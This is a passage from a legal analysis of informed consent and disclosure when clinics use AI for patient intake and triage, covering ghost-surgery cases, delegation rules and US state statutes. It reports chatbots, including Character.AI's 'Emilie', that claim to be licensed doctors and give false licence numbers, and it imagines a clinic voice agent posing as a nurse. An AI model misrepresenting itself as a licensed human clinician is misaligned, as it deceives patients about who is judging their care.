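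Courts have been fairly tolerant of shared work when the chosen surgeon stays in charge. In *Monturi v. Englewood Hospital* (1991), a New Jersey obstetrician introduced a resident to his patient as his assistant shortly before an operation to tie her fallopian tubes. A nurse testified that the resident made the first incision and then perforated the bowel. The obstetrician stayed in the room throughout and tied the tubes himself. The appeals court refused to call this ghost surgery without expert evidence that the resident became the operating surgeon by making the first incision.

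In *Starozytnyk v. Reich* (2005), from the same court, Walter Starozytnyk agreed to spinal surgery only after his surgeon promised to have the hospital's head of vascular surgery do part of it, but a different vascular surgeon did that part. The court accepted Starozytnyk's account for the purposes of the appeal but still ruled against him. The main surgeon had not committed battery, because Starozytnyk had agreed to be operated on by that surgeon and was. His other claims failed because no evidence showed that the change of assistant had injured him or that learning of it had distressed him.

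These rulings translate fairly well to triage. A nurse who lets a chat agent take the history but decides the urgency herself resembles a surgeon who leaves the routine parts to an assistant, if taking a history counts as routine. If she instead nominally supervises a dozen automated conversations at once, she is closer to a surgeon running two operating rooms. When she cannot read the answers before the agent gives out appointments, she is not doing the critical part for any of those patients.

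### The substitution argument

The jaw-pain patient could use these cases to argue that the clinic must tell her if software takes her history or sets her urgency level. Her argument would be that patients have a right to choose who treats them, and they can't refuse a substitute they don't know about. The software is such a substitute because it does what she thought a clinician was doing. Cohen says he would use this analogy if forced to argue for a breach of informed consent, though he isn't sure how persuasive it is.

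Its largest legal weakness is that battery requires touching. In an earlier ruling in *Montgomery v. Bazaz-Sehgal*, a lower Pennsylvania court said that battery needs no physical injury "but only some contact", and a chat window makes no contact. The patient also has no battery claim when software advises an emergency department nurse, because she has given the nurse permission to put the blood pressure cuff on her arm. *Perna* and most of *Grabowski* therefore have much less practical value in triage. If the jaw ache turns out to be a bad tooth, the patient has suffered no injury and, unlike Perna, cannot recover nominal damages. If it is her heart, she must prove negligence, as Hurley had to.

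This objection does not apply to the contract claim in *Grabowski*. The court let Grabowski sue Quigley for breaking an oral promise to operate, and said that any breach of contract entitles the patient to at least nominal damages. A clinic may have broken a similar promise, without touching anyone, if its website promises that a nurse will review every form but its software books appointments without that review. A patient would have to persuade a court that the website's promise was part of her agreement with the clinic. In New Jersey she would also have to overcome *Starozytnyk*, where the contract claim failed for lack of injury.

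### Whether patients choose who triages them

The right in *Perna* belonged to a man who said he had chosen his surgeon, whereas few patients choose their triage nurse. The jaw-pain patient contacts a clinic and gets whoever is on duty, and she would have little to complain about if one nurse replaced another halfway through the call. The New Jersey court said that a patient may agree to treatment by any member of a group or by a supervised resident, so a patient who calls a clinic has arguably agreed to deal with any of its staff.

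People are also more likely to expect treatment from a particular person in surgery than in other care. *Ghost Surgery*, a page from LSU Law, says that laypeople do not regard surgeons as interchangeable, and that patients think the choice of surgeon matters as much as consent to the surgery. Even in surgery, this expectation is often mistaken. Brown cites a 1996 study which found that residents performed 50 to 85 percent of operations for which patients had carefully chosen a surgeon.

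The patient's better argument is that she assumed a nurse would answer, even if she didn't mind which one. *Hurley* supports her, because Hurley had not chosen Bowen or been promised any particular assistant, and the court was troubled that Bowen was not a doctor. The Oklahoma judges wrote that doctors do not have "carte blanche" to hand their tasks to people who are not doctors. In triage, however, the person replaced is usually a nurse or a receptionist, not a doctor. The patient therefore has to argue that she cares about the difference between a trained human and a program as much as Hurley cared about the difference between a surgeon and a technician. That seems plausible when the program replaces a nurse, but less so when it replaces a receptionist reading questions off a screen.

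A substitute is also easier to hide in surgery because the patient is unconscious. According to the LSU page, this makes surgery unusual among medical treatments. A patient at a triage desk can see who is asking the questions, but a patient at a keyboard cannot, even though she is awake. She is in the same position as Perna, who could not see who was operating on her, so the objection has little force for patients at a keyboard.

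### Whether software can be a substitute

Cohen points out that the analogy depends on treating AI as another person, and that a surgeon's scalpel is not a ghost surgeon. Software looks more like an instrument when a nurse uses it to check her judgement, and more like a colleague when it does a whole task she would otherwise have done.

The undisclosed helpers in the surgical cases performed part of the operation themselves. *Ghost Surgery Including Neurosurgery and Other Surgical Subspecialties* (Epstein, 2019) describes the clearest example. At Smithtown General Hospital in New York, a medical device salesman with neither medical training nor a high school diploma put his company's prosthesis into a patient's leg. When it came loose, the hospital called him back to replace it. The state regarded him as practising medicine without a licence. He substituted for the surgeon and made the operation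 more dangerous.

*Hurley* likewise describes a non-doctor who performed significant portions of the surgery and thereby exposed the patient to a heightened risk of injury. Setting an urgency level is surely a significant portion of triage. Taking the history probably is too, since a nurse cannot weigh a symptom that nobody recorded. The increase in risk is harder to establish. If a chat agent misses heart attacks no more often than the nurses it replaced, a court that followed *Hurley*'s wording closely could find that the clinic had no duty to disclose that it used the agent.

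Cohen's example of the renowned diagnostician and his junior colleague raised a similar problem, since the wrong in it may be nothing more than suspected malpractice. To test this, he imagines a urologist who advises a patient about breast cancer without telling her his specialty, and stipulates that the advice meets the professional standard. He finds that the sense of wrongdoing doesn't clearly go away. If he is right, patients have an interest in knowing who is judging their case even when the judgement is sound. But the urologist's patient has also been misled about the person advising her, which may account for most of the wrong. It is less obvious that a patient is wronged if she had no particular belief about who would read her form and then learns that a program did.

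Oklahoma law helps with the objection that all these cases concern surgery. *Hurley* relied on *Allen v. Harrison* (2016), in which a physician sent home a patient who had swallowed a nail, with advice to eat a high-fibre diet and come back if problems arose. The patient later needed emergency surgery for a perforated bowel and sued over the lack of informed consent. The Oklahoma court defines treatment to include non-invasive care. The jaw-pain patient received similar advice to go home and wait, so her claim would be easier to bring in Oklahoma than in a state that limits informed consent to surgery.

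### The cases on a provider's experience

Other patients have sued because the surgeon they chose was less experienced than they thought. These cases are relevant to AI because they concern facts about whoever does the work rather than about the work itself.

Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon in Wisconsin, recommended surgery on Donna Johnson for an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, at the back of her brain. When she asked about his experience, he said he had done the operation dozens of times. He had operated on aneurysms in that position only twice, and never on one as large as hers. According to her witnesses, he put the risk of death or serious impairment at 2 percent. Her experts testified that one of the best surgeons in the world had a rate of 10.7 percent for comparable cases, and that the rate for a surgeon with Kokemoor's experience would be 20 to 30 percent. The surgery left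 her unable to walk.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that the jury could hear all of this evidence. Kokemoor wanted a rule that doctors need disclose only the risks of the procedure itself. The court replied that it would defy logic to make a surgeon disclose a general risk of 10 percent but not a risk of 40 percent when the surgeon is inexperienced. It reasoned that when success rates differ substantially, choosing between surgeons is choosing between treatments. Johnson knew she could go elsewhere, but that did not matter because Kokemoor had given her the impression that it made no difference who operated. The court cautioned that doctors will not always have to give patients comparative statistics.

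Most courts disagree, reasoning that only information about the procedure is material. Pennsylvania's leading case is *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001). Cloma Duttry had asked her surgeon about his experience, and he allegedly told her that he performed her cancer operation about once a month, when he had done it nine times in five years. The state's Supreme Court held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent, whether or not the patient asks about it. Information is material if a reasonable patient would consider it important, so materiality cannot vary with how inquisitive a particular patient is. The court said that a misled patient could still sue for misrepresentation, or for negligence if inexperience led to poor care. The dissenting judge did not see how a patient could give informed consent when her surgeon had exaggerated so much.

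Legislatures have since changed the law in both states. In 2013 Wisconsin replaced its patient-based standard with a physician-based one, which weakens *Kokemoor* even in Wisconsin. FindLaw's *Health Law Legislation* describes how Pennsylvania widened informed consent soon after *Duttry* through the MCARE Act. Under that statute, a physician who knowingly misrepresents her credentials, training or experience can be liable. The Iowa Supreme Court moved towards the *Kokemoor* view in *Andersen v. Khanna* (2018). The trial court had ruled that doctors have no duty to disclose their experience, but the Supreme Court held that a jury could find it material that a surgeon had never performed a particularly difficult heart procedure and had no specific training in it.

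Under the majority view, providers need not disclose facts about themselves, and a clinic's use of AI looks like such a fact. The reasoning in *Kokemoor* would require disclosure only if the software's error rate differed substantially from that of the staff it replaced. That test suits triage better than the battery cases do, because it doesn't require touching or a promise that a particular person would provide the care. But the patient's claim would then depend on error rates that the clinic may never have collected.

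Cohen suggests that these cases might also apply to AI that aims to let an ordinary clinician perform like a specialist, since one could argue that the clinician is unqualified without it. He admits that the comparison is a stretch. It fits best where software guides a call handler with no clinical training, because nearly all the medical judgement then comes from the software.

### How strong the analogy is in the jaw-pain case

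The analogy to ghost surgery is weak in variant 2, where a nurse handles the call and a risk score appears on her screen, because the nurse does the whole task that the patient expects her to do. Even the resident in *Monturi*, who may have made the first cut, did more of the work than the score does. The patient's best reply would be that the nurse merely reads out the level the software assigns, which makes her the software's assistant. The American Medical Association took that view of surgery in an opinion that the New Jersey court quoted, which said that a surgeon who only assists a resident has made the resident the operating surgeon, and that the patient must be told.

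Variant 1 resembles *Grabowski* in that someone the patient didn't know about began the work and the clinician she expected finished it. Cohen thinks *Grabowski* is a particularly good analogy for AI because software too may do only part of the job. But the chat agent never touched the patient, so she has to rely on *Hurley* and show that the agent's history-taking was both a significant portion of her care and riskier than a nurse's. She could probably show the first. The second would depend on evidence that the agent misses or drops symptoms a nurse would have caught. The analogy helps her, but probably not enough to win in most states.

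The substitution in Variant 3 is complete, as it was in *Perna*, because software makes the decision and no clinician takes part. But the patient had not chosen a particular person, as Perna had chosen Pirozzi, and a clinic could argue that she agreed to use its booking system and did use it. She can answer that a clinic's staff normally decide how urgent a case is. A court that accepted the Oklahoma rule about disclosing "who" performs significant work would have good reason to apply it when no person does that work. The analogy is therefore a fairly strong reason to tell her, although a legal claim would still require an injury and a higher risk.

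The analogy is strongest when the clinic lets the patient think the AI is human. Suppose that in variant 3 she telephones instead of typing, and a synthetic voice introduces itself as Anna from the nursing team, asks about her jaw and tells her that four days will be fine. The clinic has now given her a definite false belief about who is judging her case. The Medical Association's opinion calls an undisclosed change of surgeon "a deceit", and the LSU page describes intentionally misleading a patient about the surgeon's identity as fraud. The analogy no longer depends on her having chosen a particular nurse, because she was told she was speaking to someone from the nursing team and she was not.

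Her remedies would still vary by state. In Pennsylvania, *Duttry* leaves room for a misrepresentation claim, but the MCARE Act concerns a physician's credentials and is unlikely to cover a clinic that gives its software a nurse's name. In New Jersey, she would have to sue for lack of informed consent, because the court in *Howard* refused to let a patient bring a separate fraud claim over harm that arose from medical care, partly because such a claim would avoid the usual proof of causation. However, the deception makes causation easier to prove. Patients often stop worrying once a nurse has heard them out. If she stayed at home because she believed a nurse had done so, the false identity helped to cause the delay, the kind of link that Starozytnyk could not show.

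## Delegating history-taking and triage to others

The ghost surgery cases concern help that doctors hid, but most shared work in medicine is open and causes no trouble. A medical assistant asks why the patient has come, a student takes the history before the doctor arrives, and a paper form collects past illnesses and medicines. Clinics do not ask for separate consent to this ordinary delegation, in which a clinician hands off a task but remains responsible for it.

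A clinic can argue from this custom that if it may give intake to an assistant or a paper form without asking the patient, it may also give it to software. Cohen's comparison of AI with a journal article works best when the clinician gathers the facts herself. The argument from delegation also covers gathering the facts, so it offers the clinic a defence in variant 1, where a chat agent takes the history and a nurse decides.

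### Why patients accept delegation to people

Patients consent to these arrangements only tacitly. A patient who answers a medical assistant's questions can see who is asking and can say that she would rather tell the doctor. The assistant also has some training or a licence and works under supervision, and a clinician is responsible for the result.

Patients accept paper forms even though no trained person asks the questions. A form involves no judgement, and the clinician reads exactly what the patient wrote. The conditions for delegation therefore matter more as the clinic hands over more judgement.

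In variant 2, the clinic has delegated almost nothing to the software. In variants 1 and 3, the jaw-pain patient sees a chat window that the clinic has not labelled. She might take it for a form, a receptionist or a program, and her guess could affect her answers. If she thinks a nurse is reading, she may not mention her tiredness because she expects the nurse to ask. A one-line notice would correct this. Delegation to people has only ever required that the patient can see whom she is dealing with, and that requirement supports notice rather than informed consent. But a patient who meets a student can ask for the doctor, and a notice gives the jaw-pain patient the same freedom only if she can reach a person.

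Training is harder to compare. A licence isn't essential, since NHS 111 relies on call handlers who are not clinicians. Software could meet the condition through testing, and regulators have begun to issue something like a credential. In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its AI product, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medicine doses within limits set by a clinician. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), this was the first clearance for a product in which a large language model deals directly with patients. Clearance is narrower than a nurse's licence, however, because it covers a particular use rather than competence across many situations. Employers also know roughly what mistakes trained people make, whereas Cascella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent*,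 a guide from the insurer MedPro, quotes the concern that AI "might introduce new types of errors or biases".

American nursing rules on delegation fit the division between intake and triage fairly well. A registered nurse may let an assistant collect facts, such as a temperature or a list of medicines, but may not delegate the judgement about what they mean. The agent in variant 1 does an assistant's work as long as it only collects facts, but it goes somewhat beyond that when it chooses the follow-up questions and decides what to leave out of the summary. The agent in variant 3 sets the urgency level, which is a judgement the nurse must make.

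The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act also requires hospitals to give anyone who comes to an emergency department for care a screening examination by someone the hospital has designated as qualified. Triage does not count as that examination, so an emergency department could not send the jaw-pain patient home based on a triage program alone. The Act does not cover an ordinary clinic's website.

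Variants 1 and 3 differ in supervision, since a nurse reads the summary before anything happens in variant 1, while staff in variant 3 can only check samples afterwards and adjust the settings. A nurse who follows a doctor's standing protocol also works without consulting him on each case, but she can abandon the protocol when a caller sounds ill, and she must answer for it if she should have done so and didn't. Software cannot be answerable in that sense, and on many philosophical accounts it cannot bear moral responsibility, as Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* In variant 3, no clinician is answerable for the decision about the individual patient either.

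The delegation argument therefore works in variant 2 and fails in variant 3. In variant 1, it depends on whether the patient is given notice and on what the nurse does with the summary.

### When human review is real

A nurse who approves every summary without reading it is not supervising the software. Legislators in some states have recently tried to prevent this kind of empty review at health insurers. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a Washington law that bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when they decide whether to approve it in advance. A Utah law, effective in January 2027, requires health professionals to base such denials on their own medical judgement, separate from the AI's recommendation and "not dictated by" it. A reviewer who glances at a recommendation and clicks "approve"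 could argue that the insurer had not relied solely on AI, as the Washington law requires, but she could hardly claim to have exercised the independent judgement that the Utah law requires.

Other rules specify what the reviewer must look at. In Indiana, an insurer may not reduce a claim on the basis of AI alone unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record. Texas regulators require behaviour analysts to personally check that AI-derived information is accurate and to document the check in the client's file.

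These rules do not cover triage, but the same ideas apply. In variant 1, the nurse's review is a real check if she can read the patient's own answers as well as the summary, knows that jaw pain with unusual tiredness is worrying, and can change the urgency level before it takes effect. She also needs time to call the patient about anything the agent failed to ask. A nurse with 200 summaries in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and one phone call would use up the time for several patients.

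Even a conscientious reviewer may miss many of the AI's errors. Allen and colleagues cite research on clinicians' over-reliance on automated advice, particularly in fast-paced settings, and a meta-analysis that found humans working with AI often underperformed in tasks such as diagnosis. A clinic that relies on review as its safeguard should therefore check whether the review works.

The rate at which nurses override the software is useful but ambiguous. If they never change a triage level, the software may be excellent or the nurses may have stopped reading the transcripts. To find out, the clinic could ask another nurse to triage a sample of patients from the full transcripts without seeing the software's suggestions. If she often disagrees with the software while her colleagues almost never do, their review is probably a formality.

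Insurance laws also focus review on the decisions that hurt patients. Georgia lets insurers automate much of the approval process, but a licensed provider must review and approve any refusal of care. In triage, the equivalent of a refusal is a low urgency level. A clinic could let its agent book same-day visits without review, since a mistake there wastes an appointment, and hold every four-day booking until a nurse had looked at it. A nurse would then see the jaw-pain patient's answers. If most requests are routine, though, the clinic would save much less staff time.

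### Licences and professional titles

Licensing law could in principle settle which clinical tasks a clinic may give to software. So far, legislators have mostly restricted AI in mental health care, where seven states ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Rules for the rest of medicine tend to cover how AI may identify itself.

The clearest example is the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), approved on April 23. It bars a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician assistant or a certificate to practise medicine, and from using titles such as "Nurse", "RN", "Doctor" or "Physician". The sponsor, Representative Cindy Romer, told the Cape Gazette that the bill does not ban AI in health care but ensures that patients know who is providing their care and who is accountable (*Healthcare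 AI bill passes unanimously in the House*, 2026). Oregon has a similar law on titles, according to the American College of Radiology.

The Delaware law does not mention triage or history-taking, so it does not directly prohibit any of the three variants. It would matter if a synthetic voice introduced itself to the jaw-pain patient as "Nurse Anna", but if the voice said only "Anna from the nursing team", the clinic could argue that it had not used the title.

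Even without a law like Delaware's, a regulator could argue that a company practises medicine unlawfully when its software, which has no licence, does work reserved for licensed people. Pennsylvania has brought a case of this kind against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, describes an investigator's conversation with "Emilie", a character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It also said that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

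Taking a complaint and offering a booking is close to what an intake agent does, but Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI rests on the false claim to be a doctor. The state wants the court to order the company to stop, and Governor Shapiro's administration called the suit the first of its kind announced by a US governor. Unlike a patient suing over informed consent, the state does not have to show an injury under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act. The company told Bloomberg Government, in *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. No court had ruled on the claim by July 2026, and WHP 580 reported in *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) that the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

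White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested companion and role-playing chatbots on five other websites, and all of them gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. A clinic that labels its agent honestly would avoid this problem. A regulator who objected to variant 3 would have to make the harder argument that setting an urgency level is itself the practice of medicine or nursing. The clinic could reply that triage is not diagnosis and that unlicensed call handlers already triage patients from a script.

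In January 2026, Utah made an agreement with the company Doctronic to test AI that renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. According to Manatt Health, the board complained that nobody had consulted it and called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". The state refused the next day but promised to consult the board about future health care agreements. It pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

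The state's answer relies on human review, so it would not justify a later phase in which the AI renewed prescriptions without a physician checking them. The board's objection would then be much stronger. Triage raises the same issue, arguably in a more difficult form, because a patient renewing a prescription already has a diagnosis and a treatment that a clinician chose, whereas nobody has assessed the jaw-pain patient.

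Legislators could also license the software. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created a category of licensed AI provider and a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, with tiers based on how independently the system worked and what it did. Companies would have started with a two-year provisional licence under state supervision. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills. Under such a scheme, an outside body could check the software's competence and withdraw its licence, but patients could still be unaware that they were dealing with AI.

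### Whether software can ask for consent

A clinic that decides to ask patients for consent must also decide who will ask. *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018) summarises *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the leading American case on delegating that conversation.

Megan Shinal had a benign brain tumour that had grown back. In November 2007 she discussed it for 20 minutes with a neurosurgeon, Steven Toms. By his account, he told her that removing the whole tumour offered the best chance of long-term survival and that removing part of it was safer in the short term. She decided to have surgery but had not yet decided which kind. Over the following weeks, his physician assistant answered some of her questions, took her medical history, examined her and gave her information about the operation. She then signed the consent form. During the surgery Toms perforated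 her carotid artery, which caused a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness. Shinal testified that she would have chosen the less aggressive operation if she had known about the alternatives.

The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider information from any qualified assistant, and they found for Toms. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ordered a new trial by a vote of 4 to 3. *Seismic Shift in Pennsylvania Medical Malpractice Informed Consent Cases* (Kramer and Tran, 2017) quotes the court's holding that the duty to obtain informed consent "belongs solely to the physician". Toms had argued that the information matters, not who conveys it. The court replied that without a direct exchange a doctor cannot be confident that the patient understands. Justice Baer dissented and would have applied the ordinary rule of delegation, under which a doctor may hand the task to staff and remain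 liable. The dispute was about who explained the surgery, and the ruling did not depend on the assistant's having taken Shinal's history.

*Shinal* is no longer the law on this point, because the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 61* (2021) lets a physician delegate obtaining consent to another doctor, a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner, a midwife or certain registered nurses. *Shinal* had conflicted with the practice of many hospitals, where nurses and physician assistants hold consent conversations, according to Post & Schell's *Pennsylvania Amends MCARE Informed Consent Provisions*. Under the act, the delegate must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and must work under the physician's supervision or direction or in collaboration with the physician. If the patient asks for the physician instead, the physician must obtain the consent.

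These conditions are nearly the same as those that make ordinary delegation acceptable, with the addition of the patient's explicit right to insist on speaking with the doctor. The Act applies only to surgery and a few other procedures, so a Pennsylvania clinic does not need authorization under it to have software ask for consent to AI triage. But the Act's list of delegates does not include software, so a surgeon could not use it to delegate the whole consent conversation to a chat agent.

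Allen and colleagues surveyed 376 UK adults to test how the public would regard such an agent. Participants read about Robin, a fictional patient who needs gallbladder surgery and had discussed the operation with the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT. All three groups saw the same transcript, which GPT-4 had written, and read that the surgeon checked the consent before operating. The conversations with doctors lasted ten minutes on the morning of surgery, while the app was available for two weeks beforehand.

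| Who discussed the operation | Agreed that the consent was valid | Agreed that they would be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |

Participants accepted delegation to a junior doctor almost as readily as no delegation, which supports the view that people don't mind delegation in itself. Most also thought consent through the app was valid, but more than a third said they would be dissatisfied with the process. Participants were somewhat more willing to support a lawsuit when the app had been used, but whether Robin had been warned of the complication mattered far more. In the app group, median support for suing was 20 out of 100 if the app had mentioned the risk and 81 if it had not.

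The survey measured reactions to a story about one operation, and public opinion does not determine whether consent is legally valid. The extra time with the app may also have raised its ratings, but that advantage is realistic, since nearly half of the surgeons in an earlier UK survey said they finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less. Junior doctors also often know little about the procedures they explain.

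The survey is closest to variant 1, because a clinician checked the result. Allen and colleagues assume that software would explain and document, while a clinician would still assess whether the patient is capable of deciding and does so freely. In variant 3, nobody would make that assessment. A chat agent could clearly explain that no nurse will read the patient's answers, then ask her to press "I agree". But people who seek triage are sometimes confused, frightened or in severe pain, and a patient whose stroke has affected her understanding could press the button without being capable of deciding.

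## Statutes that require notice or consent

Under court-made law, the jaw-pain patient has little to sue over unless the clinic's silence led to an injury. Several legislatures now require clinics to tell patients about AI. These statutes generally apply even if the software made no mistake and a reasonable patient would have made the same choice. Regulators do most of the enforcing, so a patient who finds out about the AI later can complain but often cannot sue under the statute itself.

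Most of these laws require only notice. Legislators have required consent mainly when AI records therapy sessions and, in Europe, when software makes an important decision without human involvement.

### Texas

Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. The first to take effect, *S.B. No. 1188*, has applied since September 1, 2025 and mostly concerns electronic health records. One section lets a health care practitioner use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if she stays within her licence, no other law forbids that use, and she reviews the records the AI creates. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI, but the law doesn't specify when or how, and it doesn't require their agreement.

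It is unclear whether triage counts as a diagnostic purpose. Under the law, diagnostic purposes include recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. Sending the nurse a list of possible illnesses probably qualifies, but sending only an urgency score may not, because triage does not establish a diagnosis.

The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The highest penalty, $250,000, applies only to those who deliberately use protected health information for financial gain. Licensing agencies may discipline a clinic that breaks the law three or more times.

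The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), in force since January 1, 2026, matters more for triage, though most of it has nothing to do with medicine. One subsection requires government agencies to tell consumers, before or during the interaction, that they are interacting with AI. Another requires health care providers to give patients the same disclosure if AI is used "in relation to health care service or treatment". The notice must be clear and conspicuous, in plain written language, and free of manipulative design. Providers must give it even when the AI is obvious, but may do so through a link to another web page.

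The bill introduced in the Texas Legislature would have let providers make the disclosure in the waiver forms that patients sign on arrival. The enrolled law, the final text that both chambers passed, drops that wording. It doesn't clearly forbid the practice, but a sentence buried in a stack of forms would hardly be conspicuous.

Lawyers and medical organisations differ on what triggers the duty to disclose. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as arising when the patient "interacts with an artificial intelligence system". On that reading, the clinic owes no notice in variant 2, where the patient speaks only to a nurse. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory writes in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* that the law could affect "virtually any AI system" that providers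 use in connection with care. The Texas Medical Liability Trust's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* likewise describes a duty to inform patients about AI in their treatment, without limiting it to systems that patients interact with directly.

The drafting supports both sides. The health care subsection has its own trigger, which doesn't mention interaction, and the legislature told courts to construe the act broadly. But the subsection takes the content of the notice from the rule for agencies, so a provider must disclose that the patient "is interacting with" AI, which would be false in variant 2. The broad reading still seems better, since the legislature could easily have repeated "interact" in the health care subsection but didn't. A court would then have to read the phrase "is interacting with" loosely, as a duty to disclose that AI is in use.

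The deadline is also looser for health care providers than for agencies. Agencies must give notice by the time of the interaction, but providers have until the date they first provide the service or treatment, or longer in an emergency. If that service is the appointment, the clinic in variant 3 could wait until the fourth day to tell the patient that software had assessed her case. She could argue that triage is a service, but the act defines health care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides, and no such person takes part in the triage in variant 3. A clinic that removes the nurse from triage could therefore argue that it may give notice later than a clinic that keeps one.

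Only the attorney general can bring a case under HB 149, and the act expressly gives patients no right to sue. The attorney general must first notify the clinic, which then has 60 days to correct the problem, document the correction and change its policies. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. It is unclear whether a court would consider a violation curable if the patient had already waited four days without being told.

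The act presumes that the clinic used reasonable care, and a clinic that substantially follows a recognised AI risk framework is not liable for a violation its own internal review discovers. A state agency may suspend or revoke a professional's licence or fine her up to $100,000, but only after a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* warns doctors about this threat to their licences.

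### California's rule on AI messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce communications about a patient's clinical information. These communications must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout a continuing chat. In a telephone call, the patient must hear it at the start and again at the end. These rules on form are stricter than those in Texas, and California's licensing authorities enforce them.

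The duty applies only to generative AI, so a chatbot that selects questions from a fixed list may fall outside it, even if it uses a sophisticated statistical model. The duty also excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing.

The exception for reviewed messages is the most important one for intake. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the AI's communication. It makes sense to exempt a message that AI drafts and a doctor approves before sending, because the doctor has taken responsibility for it. In variant 1, a nurse reads a summary after the conversation, but no one checks the questions before the patient receives them. If the clinic could rely on the exception because a nurse read the transcript later, patients would lose the disclaimer in the conversations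 where they are most likely to mistake software for a person. The better view is that only review before the patient sees the message counts.

### The veto of SB 903

In 2026 California came close to adopting much stricter rules for mental health care. Professional bodies supported SB 903, including its sponsor, the California Psychological Association, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate approved the final version 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30.

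The operative text of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), required consent before AI could record or transcribe a therapy session or a triage conversation. If AI performed the triage, a licensed professional had to review and approve it, but the bill did not require the patient's separate consent. A patient could therefore have refused to let AI transcribe her screening, but would have relied on the professional to catch a bad urgency decision. The official summary describes the bill more broadly, as barring AI from triaging people for psychotherapy without their consent.

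The definition of consent is still one of the most careful that legislators have written for AI in health care. The patient had to agree explicitly, in speech or writing, and could withdraw consent later. The provider had to document the consent and explain the specific purpose of the AI. Accepting general terms of use did not count as consent, and neither did closing a pop-up window or agreeing because of a deception. A patient who refused to be recorded kept all her rights to care.

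SB 903 would also have let AI do some intake tasks without a professional's approval. AI could have given a patient a standard questionnaire, scored it by the questionnaire's own rules and sent the result to a professional. Without that approval, it could not have used the score to judge how urgent her need was or to advise her. This matches the nursing rule that an assistant may collect facts but not interpret them. AI could also have booked appointments, as long as the booking involved no triage.

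Hospitals objected to the restrictions on triage. In a letter to an Assembly committee, published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition argued that an earlier version of the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care at the right time. The coalition described these tools as support for a licensed provider's judgement. That description fits a tool that gives its result to a nurse, but not one that books the visit itself. The approval rule would have had the most effect on tools that book visits.

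The governor gave similar reasons. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, reports that he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on protecting professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements. Because his example concerns approval by professionals, the veto is weak evidence that he opposed asking patients for consent.

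Newsom signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed people. Under California's usual timetable, it takes effect in January 2027. The law restricts what AI may do but does not require anyone to tell the patient about its use. Its effect on autonomous triage depends on whether setting an urgency level is a reserved function.

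### Utah, Illinois and Colorado

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act originally required people in regulated occupations, such as doctors and nurses, to tell clients when they were interacting with generative AI while receiving services. In 2025 the legislature limited this duty to high-risk interactions, which include collecting health data and giving personalised medical advice that someone could reasonably rely on. The duty therefore clearly covers an AI agent that takes a patient's history. The professional must disclose the AI in writing before a written exchange or aloud at the start of a spoken one. The Act does not require the patient's consent, and fines are up to $2,500 per violation.

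Utah defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight. As in California, a patient could answer the same questions from two agents and be entitled to notice from only one. The duty to give notice also doesn't cover a risk score on a nurse's screen, because the patient never interacts with it.

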